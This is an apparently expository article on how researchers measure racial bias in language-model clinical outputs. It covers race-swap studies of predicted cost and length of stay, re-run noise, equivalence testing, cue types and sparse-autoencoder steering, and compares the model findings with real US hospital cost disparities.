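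Here $\text{count}_{ij}$ is how often a word appears in text $j$ about encounter $i$, and $\alpha_i$ adjusts for differences between encounters in how often the word is used. $\text{Black}_{ij}$ is 1 for the Black version and 0 for the White version. If $\beta$ were 0.2, the word would appear about 22% more often in the Black version than in the White version of the same encounter at the same polarity, because $e^{0.2}$ is about 1.22. The polarity score should leave out the word being counted, because otherwise a word such as "alarming" would affect the score that the model holds fixed.

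Controlling for sentiment would probably change little for the HIV instructions. In a simple linear model, the part of a racial difference in a word's use that runs through sentiment is the sentiment gap multiplied by how much the word's use changes with sentiment. Suppose each rise of 0.1 in polarity goes with one fewer use of "risk". The largest gap in average polarity in the preprint was about 0.01, which would account for only a tenth of a use per text. Any larger racial difference in wording would therefore remain almost unchanged after the control, provided that tone and wording are related in the same way for every group.

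### When the control hides part of the effect

Sentiment may itself be a result of race. If the label "Black" leads a model to write about drug use, and that topic makes the text more negative, controlling for sentiment removes part of the effect that the researcher is looking for. This invented example has 100 texts for each label:

| | Black version | White version |
|---|---|---|
| Negative texts | 60 | 20 |
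| Negative texts that mention drug use | 30 | 10 |
| Neutral texts | 40 | 80 |
| Neutral texts that mention drug use | 4 | 8 |
| All texts that mention drug use | 34 | 18 |

Half of the negative texts and a tenth of the neutral ones mention drug use, regardless of the racial label. A researcher who controls for sentiment therefore finds no racial difference. But 34 of the Black versions mention drug use, compared with 18 of the White versions. If this gap is larger than chance would produce, the label must have caused it, since nothing else changed.

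Controlling for sentiment can also create a false difference in content. Suppose the label "Black" and warnings about bleeding both make texts more negative, and the warnings are equally common for both labels. Among equally negative texts, the White versions would contain more bleeding warnings, because their negativity would have to come from something other than the label.

Studies of real patients often control for differences between groups in age, illness or income. Changing only the racial cue in a prompt already removes those differences, so the comparison without a sentiment control tests the main question of whether the cue changes the text. Adding the control tests the narrower question of whether the cue changes the text other than through tone.

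The same problem would arise with the reports that Yang and colleagues collected. A cancer diagnosis could make a report more negative and raise its predicted cost. If race had affected the diagnosis, comparing only equally negative reports would hide some of the resulting difference in cost.

### Differences that a tone score can miss

The marijuana result comes from Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Clinical*. They combined ages, diagnoses, treatments and other details into 12,960 invented psychiatric patients. Each combination of details appeared with three ethnic labels: White British, Afro-Caribbean, and first-generation Afro-Caribbean. Two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, wrote four documents per patient. Because the Afro-Caribbean patients had twice as many documents, rates are easier to compare than totals:

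| Word and model | White British: mentions | Per 1,000 documents | Afro-Caribbean: mentions | Per 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana, Llama | 25 | 1.4 | 1,189 | 34.4 |
| Cocaine, Llama | 259 | 15.0 | 1,857 | 53.7 |
| Marijuana, Mistral | 26 | 1.5 | 77 | 2.2 |

Sharoff and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. Some of Llama's documents repeated the same passage two or three times, which inflates the counts, but repetition alone is unlikely to explain a 24-fold gap across more than 50,000 documents. The counts may also include denials, such as "no history of cocaine use". The researchers give no ethnic breakdown for "cannabis", which Llama used more than three times as often as "marijuana".

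They did not score sentiment either, so the experiment doesn't establish that the documents had equal tone. It does show that a large relative difference can involve a rare word. Even for Afro-Caribbean patients, Llama used "marijuana" only about three times per hundred documents, far too rarely to be among the fifty most common words that Hanna and colleagues tested.

Reading level can also differ by race. In *Even with ChatGPT, race matters*, Amin, Forman and Davis (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to simplify 750 radiology reports. Each prompt began with "I am a ___ patient", with the blank filled by one of five racial categories from the US census. GPT-3.5 wrote at a significantly higher grade level for White and Asian patients than for Black patients and for American Indian or Alaska Native patients. GPT-4 wrote at a higher level for Asian patients than for American Indian or Alaska Native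 patients and for Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients.

Grade level and sentiment measure different things. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which Hanna and colleagues used, depends only on the length of sentences and words:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

"Your scan showed hepatic steatosis" has five words and ten syllables, which puts it at about a grade 10 reading level. "Your scan showed fat in your liver" means the same thing in a similarly neutral tone, but it has seven words and eight syllables, which puts it below grade 1.

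Hanna and colleagues found no racial difference in reading level for the same two GPT models. Their result may differ from that of the radiology experiment because the radiology prompts, like the questions to ChatGPT about HIV, came from users who stated their own race. Sample size also matters. If grade levels typically vary by two grades, an ordinary comparison of two labels could detect a gap of about 0.2 grades with 750 reports but only about 0.55 with 100 encounters. A significant gap in the radiology experiment could therefore be too small for patients to notice. A higher reading level is also not necessarily better, since simpler wording can make a report easier to understand or leave out useful detail.

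Doctors can also compare the content directly. Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, gave GPT-4o 84 pairs of questions about seriously ill patients, varying the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis within each pair. Three palliative care doctors judged that most paired answers differed in content but had similar syntax and structure. In 91% of their ratings, they said the ideal answers should not differ.

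The doctors identified bias in 26% of all ratings, and in 34% of those where only ethnicity changed. But they often disagreed, with at least one seeing bias in 57% of the pairs and a majority in only 15%. Human readers can catch a missing treatment that wouldn't affect a tone score, but their judgements are less consistent than a word count.

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) used 98 fixed clinical sentences instead of generated text and measured how the patient's demographic label changed the probability of particular words. The probability of "agitated" shifted in opposite directions for Black patients and for Hispanic and Asian men. ClinicalBERT is an older model that fills in words rather than writing reports, so the result doesn't carry over to GPT models. The same method could be used on GPT models whose developers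 make word probabilities available, and it would detect shifts too small to show up in a few hundred texts.

Inoffensive language doesn't guarantee equal judgements either. In *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seven models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, passed every check for stigmatising language when they answered questions about a child of unstated race. When the researchers asked which of two otherwise identical children had the higher risk of obesity, most models usually chose the Black or Hispanic child over the White child, a pattern that a check limited to offensive wording would have missed. Both children appeared in the same prompt, so this was not a race swap, and the question encouraged the model to pick one. Obesity is also more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States.

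### Stigmatising language and treatment decisions

Small differences in wording can affect care if another model reads the text. Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) with nine models, including GPT-5.4. They wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, then replaced up to 21 passages with language that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'"

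Each note came in 128 versions with different names, ages, genders and races. The sickle cell notes described only Black patients, so the researchers varied the gender of the patient's partner instead of race. Combining the 128 versions with 15 levels and types of wording made 1,920 prompts per model and condition, or 69,120 in total. The models chose among four treatment options, which the researchers scored from 0 for the most limited to 100 for the most extensive.

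All nine models tended to choose less extensive treatment after reading stigmatising notes, and even one stigmatising sentence produced a significant shift. Wording had a far larger effect than any demographic characteristic. Huang and colleagues conclude that the main risk of unequal care from AI is moving from explicit demographic cues to biased language in the notes.

That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. The researchers compared up to 21 changed passages with a change in one demographic detail, so wording had a larger effect partly because more of the text changed. The stigmatising notes also changed some of the information. In the sickle cell case, the neutral note includes the fact that the patient could not get his last refill of a medicine, while the stigmatising note describes him as "poorly compliant" and adds that he swore at a nurse. A model might respond to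 those details as well as to the tone. The lowest-scoring option is also not always the worst care, because more treatment can do harm.

The experiment is still relevant to race because it suggests how a racial difference could pass from one document to the next. If a model wrote "insists" more often for Black patients, a second model could recommend less treatment after reading the note, even if it ignored race completely. Huang and colleagues themselves added the stigmatising language to the notes and did not test whether models write it more often for one racial group.

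Human readers respond to such wording too. According to *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, earlier research found that the term "substance abuser" provoked more negative attitudes among healthcare providers than "substance use disorder" did, and made appropriate treatment less likely.

Language that undermines a patient's credibility can be too rare to change an average sentiment score much. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* found it in only 0.82% of about 13 million clinicians' notes. At that rate, it would appear in about three of 400 discharge instructions. Searching for such language directly is a better test, but it needs many more texts.

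### Equal tone as evidence of equal treatment

Equal tone and reading level are still evidence of equal treatment, since a colder or harder-to-read text could do harm even if it contained the same advice. Hanna and colleagues' results make large, consistent differences in tone or reading level unlikely for discharge instructions.

Sentiment can also indicate whether content differs. In Rickman's study, Llama 3 showed no gender differences in sentiment, themes or word counts. Google's Gemma wrote more negative summaries for men than for women and focused more on men's physical and mental health. For these two models, the sentiment scores agreed with the more detailed tests of content.

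In their review, Omar and colleagues report racial or ethnic bias in 10 of 11 studies, but warn that studies without an effect are less likely to be published. The count appears too high, because the review's table lists two of the 11, including the HIV study, as finding no significant bias.

The evidence is weakest for rare differences. If a model added a warning about drug use to 3% of the African American versions and to none of the others, 100 encounters would produce about three such texts. Average polarity would barely change, and even a direct comparison of the counts, three against zero, would give a p-value of about 0.25.

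A non-significant result also doesn't establish that two groups are equal. An equivalence test would give stronger evidence that they are similar. The researcher decides in advance the largest gap that wouldn't matter, for example 0.02 in polarity, and checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between -0.02 and 0.02. An interval from -0.005 to 0.015 would pass, while one from -0.01 to 0.03 would not, although neither gap is statistically significant. Hanna and colleagues could apply this test to their existing scores. They could also search the same texts for advice about sensitive topics, such as drug use and missed medication, and compare how often it appears in the four versions of each encounter.

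## Telling a race effect from a model's own variation

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a change in its answer after a race swap may not be due to race. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Hanna and colleagues compared repeated runs with the same racial label, which would have measured this variation. Young and Matthews did measure it in their November 2026 audit of pain management, and found that changing the patient's race or sex altered the models' answers about as often as rerunning the identical prompt. They did not test predicted cost or length of stay, so their result doesn't settle the question for those outcomes.

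### How re-run noise affects a flip rate

Suppose a model predicts whether each of 200 patients will stay in hospital for more than a week. Rerunning the same prompts changes 18 answers (9%), while changing the race label from Black to White changes 20 (10%). The two extra changes are very weak evidence of a race effect, since rerunning the prompts alone would usually change between 10 and 26 answers.

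Race could still have an effect even when the flip rate is this close to the noise. If 18 of the 20 flipped predictions went from a short stay to a long one when the label changed to White, and two went the other way, the p-value would be 0.0004. If ten went each way, there would be no sign of a consistent effect. The flip rate is 10% in both cases, so researchers need to test the direction of the changes as well as count them.

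Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show why flip rates are so insensitive. For a yes-or-no answer, let $f_W$ and $f_B$ be the re-run noise for the White and Black versions, and $\delta$ the difference between the two versions in the probability of a "yes". The expected flip rate is:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{f_W + f_B}{2} + \delta^2$$

For example, suppose the model predicts a long stay for the same patient in 60% of runs with the label "White" and 50% with the label "Black". Two runs with the label "White" disagree 48% of the time, two with the label "Black" 50%, and one of each also 50%. The racial gap of ten percentage points therefore raises the rate of disagreement by only one point, from an average of 49% between runs with the same label to 50% between runs with different labels.

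Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how much a clinical AI agent's decisions vary when its input stays the same. They ran the agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases. It made six yes-or-no decisions per case, and the decision differed in 8.7% of comparisons between two runs. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. All ten runs gave the same answer in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision.

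Across six models, the average noise ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor developer predicted it. None of the six was a GPT model, so these figures are not estimates of the noise in GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding demographic phrases to medical questions changed 20.3% of answers. The noise figures suggest caution about such results, because some models change that many answers when no phrase is added.

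At zero temperature, three of four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer no longer gave different answers to the same prompt. Answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which they reached through an online service, still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. Testing at zero temperature can also exaggerate an effect. If a label raises the probability of a long-stay answer from 49% to 51%, the answer flips every time at zero temperature, but at an ordinary setting the share of long-stay answers rises by only two percentage points.

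### The missing comparison in the cost and HIV studies

Yang and colleagues had ten reports for each patient and label, so they could have split the White reports into two groups of five and compared them. A stricter check would be to make two copies of each case, insert the word "White" into each copy separately, and generate ten reports from each. That would also capture any accidental rewording by the model that edited the cases.

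The missing check matters little for the win rates. A comparison between two sets of White reports would give a win rate near 50%, since neither set has an advantage. Variation between runs can't push the win rate consistently towards one group, and the tests that count each patient once already allow for chance departures from 50%.

The check matters more for the size of a gap in dollars. Suppose the predicted cost for one patient has a standard deviation of $20,000 between runs. With 200 patients and one report per version, two sets of White reports would differ in average cost by up to about $3,900 in 95% of experiments. With ten reports per version, the figure falls to about $1,240. So even with ten reports, the model's own variation could explain a White-Black gap of $1,000, but it would be unlikely to explain a gap of $3,000.

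The model's own variation matters most for the manual reading. The readers found marked differences in diagnosis between racial groups in 21 of 200 cases. Like a flip rate, that count includes differences in any direction, and reports written at high temperature can differ in diagnosis even when the label stays the same. The readers had three reports per label, so they could have counted how often the White reports for one patient differed in diagnosis. If that happened in 15 cases, little would be left for race to explain. The invented safari for Black patients is harder to dismiss as noise, because it fits a stereotype.

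Hanna and colleagues had only one set of instructions per encounter and label, so they would have needed new texts to compare sets with the same label. If four sets all labeled "Asian" gave a chi-square statistic of about 6 for the ten most common words, then GPT-3.5-turbo's 6.02 across four different labels would be about what the model's own variation produces.

### The 2026 audit of pain management

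Young and Matthews began with four freely downloadable models and six cases of acute pain, such as a broken thigh bone and a migraine. Each patient appeared as a man or woman who was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller.

A larger second study used the same six cases plus 50 Q-Pain cases about whether to offer an opioid and at what dose. It tested 17 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and two gpt-oss models, in 24 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting.

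The researchers compared every other identity with a White man on the same case and, where possible, the same random seed. If two prompts share a seed, and so the same random choices, the answers should usually match unless the label has an effect. This table from the first study gives the share of comparisons in which the decision to recommend a strong opioid changed, with race and sex stated:

| Model | Identical prompt, different seed | Different identity, different seed | Different identity, same seed |
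|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 19.3% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1% | 18.8% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 4.5% | 2.9% |

For Gemma, changing the patient's identity along with the seed altered 19.3% of decisions, slightly more than the 17.9% altered by changing the seed alone. In the second study, changing the identity raised the flip rate by a median of only 0.5 percentage points above the noise.

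Sharing a seed did not help every model. It made no difference for GPT-4.1 mini or for any of the seeded configurations that reasoned at length before answering, and two models did not accept a seed. Long outputs probably diverge once one word differs, so a shared seed is unlikely to help much with nine-section medical reports.

In the first study, no difference remained significant after correction. In the second, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after a correction across the whole study. When the researchers corrected only for the seven identities compared within each model, cue and outcome, six differences remained significant. In all six, Black patients received higher pain ratings or more frequent opioid offers than White men. The ratings differed by at most 0.17 points, and the opioid offers were about ten percentage points more frequent. One of the six differences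 came from an OpenAI model, gpt-oss 120B.

Young and Matthews did not register their hypotheses in advance and wrote them after seeing the first study's results, so they describe the analysis as exploratory.

### "No difference detected" and "equivalent"

A small or noisy experiment can miss even a large gap, so "no difference detected" is a weaker result than "equivalent". To pass an equivalence test, the data have to rule out a gap as large as the chosen margin $m$. For an estimated gap $\hat{d}$ with standard error SE, the 90% confidence interval lies within the margin if:

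$$|\hat{d}| + 1.645 \times \text{SE} < m$$

The following invented results compare predicted stays for White and Black patients, with a margin of half a day:

| Estimated gap | 90% interval | Statistically significant? | Equivalent within half a day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 days | -0.2 to 0.4 | No | Yes |
| 0.1 days | -1.5 to 1.7 | No | No |
| 0.2 days | 0.1 to 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.2 days | 0.7 to 1.7 | Yes | No |

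The first two experiments have the same estimate and neither detects a difference, but only the first gives a hospital good reason to treat the predictions as equal. In the third, race has a real effect, but it is too small to matter by the chosen standard.

In the audit by Young and Matthews, every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point on the ten-point scale. One point is a wide margin for bias between groups, since it is half the change that patients with chronic pain typically consider important. But 237 of the 238 differences on the Q-Pain cases were also equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point.

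The opioid results are weaker. With only six cases, the first study could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points. On the 50 Q-Pain cases, 229 of 238 differences in opioid offers were equivalent within ten points, but nine of 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid in at least 95% of responses, which left little room for differences.

Showing equivalence for length of stay would take more patients than Yang and colleagues used. Suppose the gap between the White and Black predictions varies from patient to patient with a standard deviation of four days. With 200 patients, the estimated average gap would have to be under an hour to show equivalence within a half-day margin. With 800, it could be up to about six hours.

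### Names, stated labels and other cues

Yang and colleagues stated race with explicit labels, which may make a model more cautious than names would. But names are also a weaker signal of race, so using them instead could produce a larger or smaller racial gap.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of signalling that a user was Black or White: a stated label, a first name, dialect and an earlier conversation. Across 14.8 million prompts, users asked for advice on health, salary or the law. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and two smaller models, giving nine combinations of model and topic.

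In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results about which racial group got the more favourable answer. Using only one cue would have given a different direction from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases.

Part of the reason is that models often don't infer race from the subtler cues. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify the user's race, it recognised Black users 99.3% of the time from a stated label, but only 9% to 36% of the time from names, depending on the list. So when an experiment finds no effect of names, the model may simply not have inferred the patient's race. Cues can also change answers for other reasons. One of the smaller models never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than any other model's.

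Young and Matthews did not find the disadvantage they expected for Black and Hispanic patients when they used names to indicate race. Black patients received slightly higher average pain ratings than White patients in 15 of 17 configurations with stated racial labels, and in 12 with names. This fits the idea that training makes models respond with special care to an explicit racial label, but they did not test that explanation.

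Gemma rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names. The average gap was 0.13 points for "Greg Baker" and 0.01 for "Todd Walsh". If the researchers had used only "Greg Baker", they might have concluded that the model underrated White men's pain.

### Short answers, rankings and full reports

The form of answer a model is asked for, such as a rating or a ranking, may matter as much as the racial cue. In an earlier test on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, judged applications that differed only in the name.

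The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. For ranking, the researchers could use equivalence tests to rule out a penalty as large as the published one when the task was hiring, but not when it was lending or triage.

Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places. In standardised terms, this was about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference could be due to chance. When four candidates had identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed.

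A researcher who showed a model four versions of one patient that differed in race, and asked which would cost most, could therefore get only ties. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by requesting each report in a new conversation. They calculated win rates by comparing these separate forecasts, not by asking the model to rank the patients.

All the answers in that experiment were whole numbers, and the pain audit also required short, structured answers. Young and Matthews acknowledge that this format may suppress a bias that free text would reveal. They stored the models' one-sentence explanations but did not analyse them. Short answers may also help explain why about four-fifths of the *FIRE-Bench* agent's comparisons were ties.

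Short answers may overstate bias. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) warns that constrained tasks can exaggerate associations that would be unlikely to appear elsewhere.

Turning on a model's reasoning makes it write at length before it answers, which partly tests whether longer thinking exposes a hidden bias. In the pain audit, reasoning changed the overall ratings and opioid decisions of several models, but only one racial difference changed significantly after correction. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned on reasoning for two models, the small advantage for Black applicants in hiring almost disappeared. Neither result suggests that longer thinking exposes a hidden bias, but reasoning about a fixed question differs from inventing a patient's test results and treatment.

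### From pain care to predicted cost and length of stay

As of early December 2026, researchers appear to have tested most of these possibilities only on other tasks:

| Possibility | Tested on other tasks | Tested on predicted cost or stay |
|---|---|---|
| Some differences are re-run noise | Yes, on clinical decisions and pain | No comparison of a label with itself |
| Names give different results from stated labels | Yes, on pain and on health, salary and legal advice | No |
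| Short answers hide an effect that full reports show | Only indirectly, by turning on reasoning | Only indirectly, because the *FIRE-Bench* agent also had a small sample and probably a later model |
| Ranking gives different results from separate judgements | Yes, on charitable aid, hiring, lending and triage | No |

The pain results are a poor substitute for the missing tests because pain ratings have far fewer possible values than predicted costs. Pain ratings have 11 possible values, and the models in the first study used only two to four of them. For each case, Llama 3.2 gave every patient the same rating. A predicted cost can take almost any value, and small changes in the diagnosis or treatment plan can change it by thousands of dollars.

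The same model family can also show a racial gap on one task but not on another. Young and Matthews cite an earlier test by an unrelated team in which race did not influence GPT-4's pain ratings or opioid recommendations for 40 real cases, but Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to predict longer hospital stays for White patients. Finding no racial gap in a model's pain ratings is therefore weak evidence about its other predictions.

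Even within pain care, a result for one outcome may not hold for another. Young and Matthews compared a compressed copy of Gemma 3 run on their own computer with a higher-precision copy accessed online. The two copies gave almost the same pain ratings, but the online copy recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often.

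## Why race may change a prediction, and when the change is bias

A racial label probably changes a model's predictions through associations in its training text. Researchers have found such associations inside other models, but have not traced one to a predicted cost or length of stay. GPT-3.5-turbo predicted longer stays for White patients, but White patients in US hospitals tend to have shorter stays than Black patients. This conflicts with Yang and colleagues' argument that their results mirror real disparities, and it makes the prediction hard to defend even for people who would accept a racial difference that matched real outcomes.

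### How one word could raise a predicted cost

Yang and colleagues hypothesise that changing a patient's race alters the "language prior", the probabilities of the next words. Almost any changed word shifts later probabilities a little, so the hypothesis explains the racial gap only if those shifts consistently favour one group. The researchers attribute such a consistent pattern to biases from the models' training.

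In a full report, the diagnosis can pass the effect on to the cost. If $r$ is the racial label and $d$ is a diagnosis that the model might write, the expected cost is:

$$E[\text{cost} \mid r] = \sum_d P(d \mid r)\, E[\text{cost} \mid d, r]$$

Suppose a patient has a shadow on a chest scan. The model writes either "lung cancer" and predicts a cost of $80,000, or "infection" and predicts $30,000. The predicted cost of each diagnosis is the same for every race. If the model writes "lung cancer" in 30% of cases when the patient is labeled White and 20% when the same patient is labeled Black, the average predicted cost is $45,000 for White patients and $40,000 for Black patients. The race label changes the average by $5,000 only because it changes how often the model writes each diagnosis.

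The manual readers found more cancer diagnoses in the White versions, which fits this account. But other accounts would fit too. For example, the word "White" might make an expensive private hospital a more likely setting for the case. Yang and colleagues had only the models' outputs, which can't show which association raised the predicted cost.

### Looking for race inside a model

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace examined the internal workings of two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites this list as a longer one, here with about 16,000 numbers, most of them zero. Each number in the new list is called a latent and ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept.

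The researchers gave the models discharge summaries of patients who identified as Black or White and recorded each latent's highest value in each summary. They trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's race from those values. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, so the classifier had to rely mostly on other clues.

In both models, the most predictive latent responded to the term "African-American". On its own, this latent gave a randomly chosen Black patient's summary a higher value than a White patient's about 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one. Guessing would give 50%. The latent also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to cocaine use, jail, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police.

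Ahsan and Wallace found a similar latent in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It responded to mentions of Black patients, but also to a history of cocaine abuse and to a patient's son being in jail. This is the study's only evidence about an OpenAI model, and the researchers didn't test whether the latent affected the model's answers.

For the Gemma models they did run such a test, using a technique called steering. They raised the latent's value artificially while the model processed a patient's notes:

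$$z'_r = z_r + \alpha\, z_{\max}$$

Here $z_r$ is the latent's normal value, $z_{\max}$ is the highest value of any latent for that input, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. The models then answered whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with latents for White people lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one.

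None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason. In one example, the steered model cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. A doctor who relied on such an explanation would not learn that a race-related signal had changed the answer.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. The researchers chose $\alpha$ partly by how many "yes" answers it produced in a separate sample, which favours a large effect. The latents for White people came from later layers of the models, so the two kinds of steering are not directly comparable. Because the Black latent also responds to violence and jail, raising it may directly suggest that the patient is violent, as well as that the patient is Black.

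### Removing the effect

If a latent carries a stereotype, setting it to zero might remove the stereotype from the output. Ahsan and Wallace tried this on a simple task, in which the models invented a patient with a given condition. They compared it with an added instruction to avoid stereotypes. The table gives the share of 500 invented patients who were Black:

| Condition | Model | No change | Added instruction | Latent set to zero |
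|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The method worked much less well on real patient notes. The researchers inserted a Black or White label and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. The Black label raised the log-odds of "yes" over "no" by between 0.15 and 0.51. If the model would otherwise put a patient's risk at 50%, the label would raise it to between 54% and 62%. On the Q-Pain cases, the smaller model leaned towards offering Black patients medication and the larger one leaned against it.

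Setting seven to nine race-related latents to zero left three of these five gaps unchanged and reduced the other two by only 0.03 and 0.05. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race worked better and reduced four of the five gaps. But it overcorrected on cocaine abuse, where the model became more likely to answer "yes" for White patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a model may represent race in one place for a simple task but spread it across many clinical concepts when it processes a real note. If so, removing the racial information could also remove medical information the model needs.

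These results make Yang and colleagues' hypothesis more plausible, because they show that a model can link race with unrelated concepts and that changing an internal signal for race can change a clinical answer. But the experiments did not cover cost or length of stay, and researchers can't repeat them on GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 because OpenAI has not released access to the models' activations.

### Exaggerated links between race and disease

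GPT-4 also overstated some groups' share of the patients with certain diseases. Zack and colleagues (2024) wrote ten prompts that asked for an invented patient with a given diagnosis and ran each 100 times. When the diagnosis was sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, GPT-4 described a Black woman 81% of the time, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital, where some of the researchers work. Sarcoidosis is more common in Black people and in women, but Black women make up less than 81% of patients.

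A model that invents stereotyped patients won't necessarily misdiagnose real ones. Asked for a single example, it may simply pick the most typical patient every time. The exaggeration becomes dangerous if the model also uses it in the other direction, to infer the disease from the patient's race. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

$$\frac{P(\text{disease} \mid \text{Black})}{P(\text{disease} \mid \text{White})} = \frac{P(\text{Black} \mid \text{disease})}{P(\text{White} \mid \text{disease})} \times \frac{P(\text{White})}{P(\text{Black})}$$

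Suppose a population is 80% White and 20% Black, and half of the patients with a disease are Black. A Black person's risk is then four times a White person's. A model that overestimated the Black share of these patients as 80% would put a Black person's risk at sixteen times a White person's, and could suggest the disease for many Black patients who don't have it.

Zack and colleagues found signs of this in diagnosis too, when they asked GPT-4 for ten possible diagnoses in each of 19 teaching cases. In 37% of the cases, changing the patient's gender or race significantly affected how highly it ranked the correct diagnosis. It ranked acute HIV and syphilis as more likely for patients from racial minorities than for White patients, much as GPT-3.5-turbo diagnosed HIV in a Black patient and a cyst in a White one.

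GPT-4 also answered 23% of questions about traits such as honesty and pain tolerance differently depending on race, ethnicity or gender. It was more likely to rate Black men as abusing the opioid Percocet than it was to rate women of any of the four racial groups that way. Since this compares men with women, gender may explain the difference just as well as race.

These findings come from a model that is now obsolete. Ahsan and Wallace have since found similarly skewed demographics in the patients Gemma 2 generates, and Omar, Agbareia and colleagues found that GPT-5's emergency decisions still varied with demographic labels. Neither result shows how strongly current GPT models link race with particular diseases.

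### Spending per year and cost per admission

To support their claim about real disparities, Yang and colleagues cite Dieleman and colleagues (2021), who estimated that US health spending per person was highest for White people, followed by Black, Hispanic and Asian people. *Trends in Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures Among Senior Medicare Fee-for-service Enrollees*, which covers older Americans from 2007 to 2020, found the same order. After adjustment for differences between patients, yearly spending was 11% lower for Black enrollees than for White enrollees, about 20% lower for Hispanic enrollees and 30% lower for Asian enrollees.

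But the models predicted the cost of one illness, not a year of health care. A group can have lower yearly costs but higher costs per admission. In an invented example, people in one group average ten clinic visits a year at $300 each and 0.10 hospital admissions at $20,000 each, for a yearly total of $5,000. People in another group average four visits at $300 each and 0.12 admissions at $22,000 each, for a yearly total of $3,840.

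The Medicare figures suggest this distinction matters. Spending was 12% lower for Black enrollees than for White enrollees under Part B, which covers doctors and outpatient care, but only 2% lower under Part A, which mainly covers hospital stays.

For single admissions, the order largely reverses. Miller, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Inpatient Stays Involving Sepsis, 2016–2021*, give official national figures for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Racial disparities in women with ST elevation myocardial infarction* covers women with a severe type of heart attack, *Racial disparities in pedestrian-related injury hospitalizations in the United States* covers injured pedestrians, and *Racial Disparities in Transcatheter Edge-to-Edge Repair Versus Open Mitral Valve Surgery* covers two kinds of heart valve procedure. Only the pedestrian figures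 in this table are adjusted for differences between patients:

| Average per admission | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days in hospital, sepsis | 8.6 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| Days in hospital, heart attack | 4.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Cost, heart attack | $23,847 | $25,796 | $27,398 | $32,059 |
| Cost, pedestrian injury | $17,300 | $19,000 | $18,500 | $19,600 |
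| Charge, heart valve procedure | $212,715 | $255,844 | $292,812 | $283,508 |

A charge is what the hospital bills, while a cost is what it spends to provide the care. The models had to predict the cost "if no insurance", which is probably closer to a charge. White patients have the lowest figure for both. Sepsis costs fit the same pattern, at $37,600 for Asian and Pacific Islander patients and $36,400 for Hispanic patients, compared with at most $31,500 for White patients.

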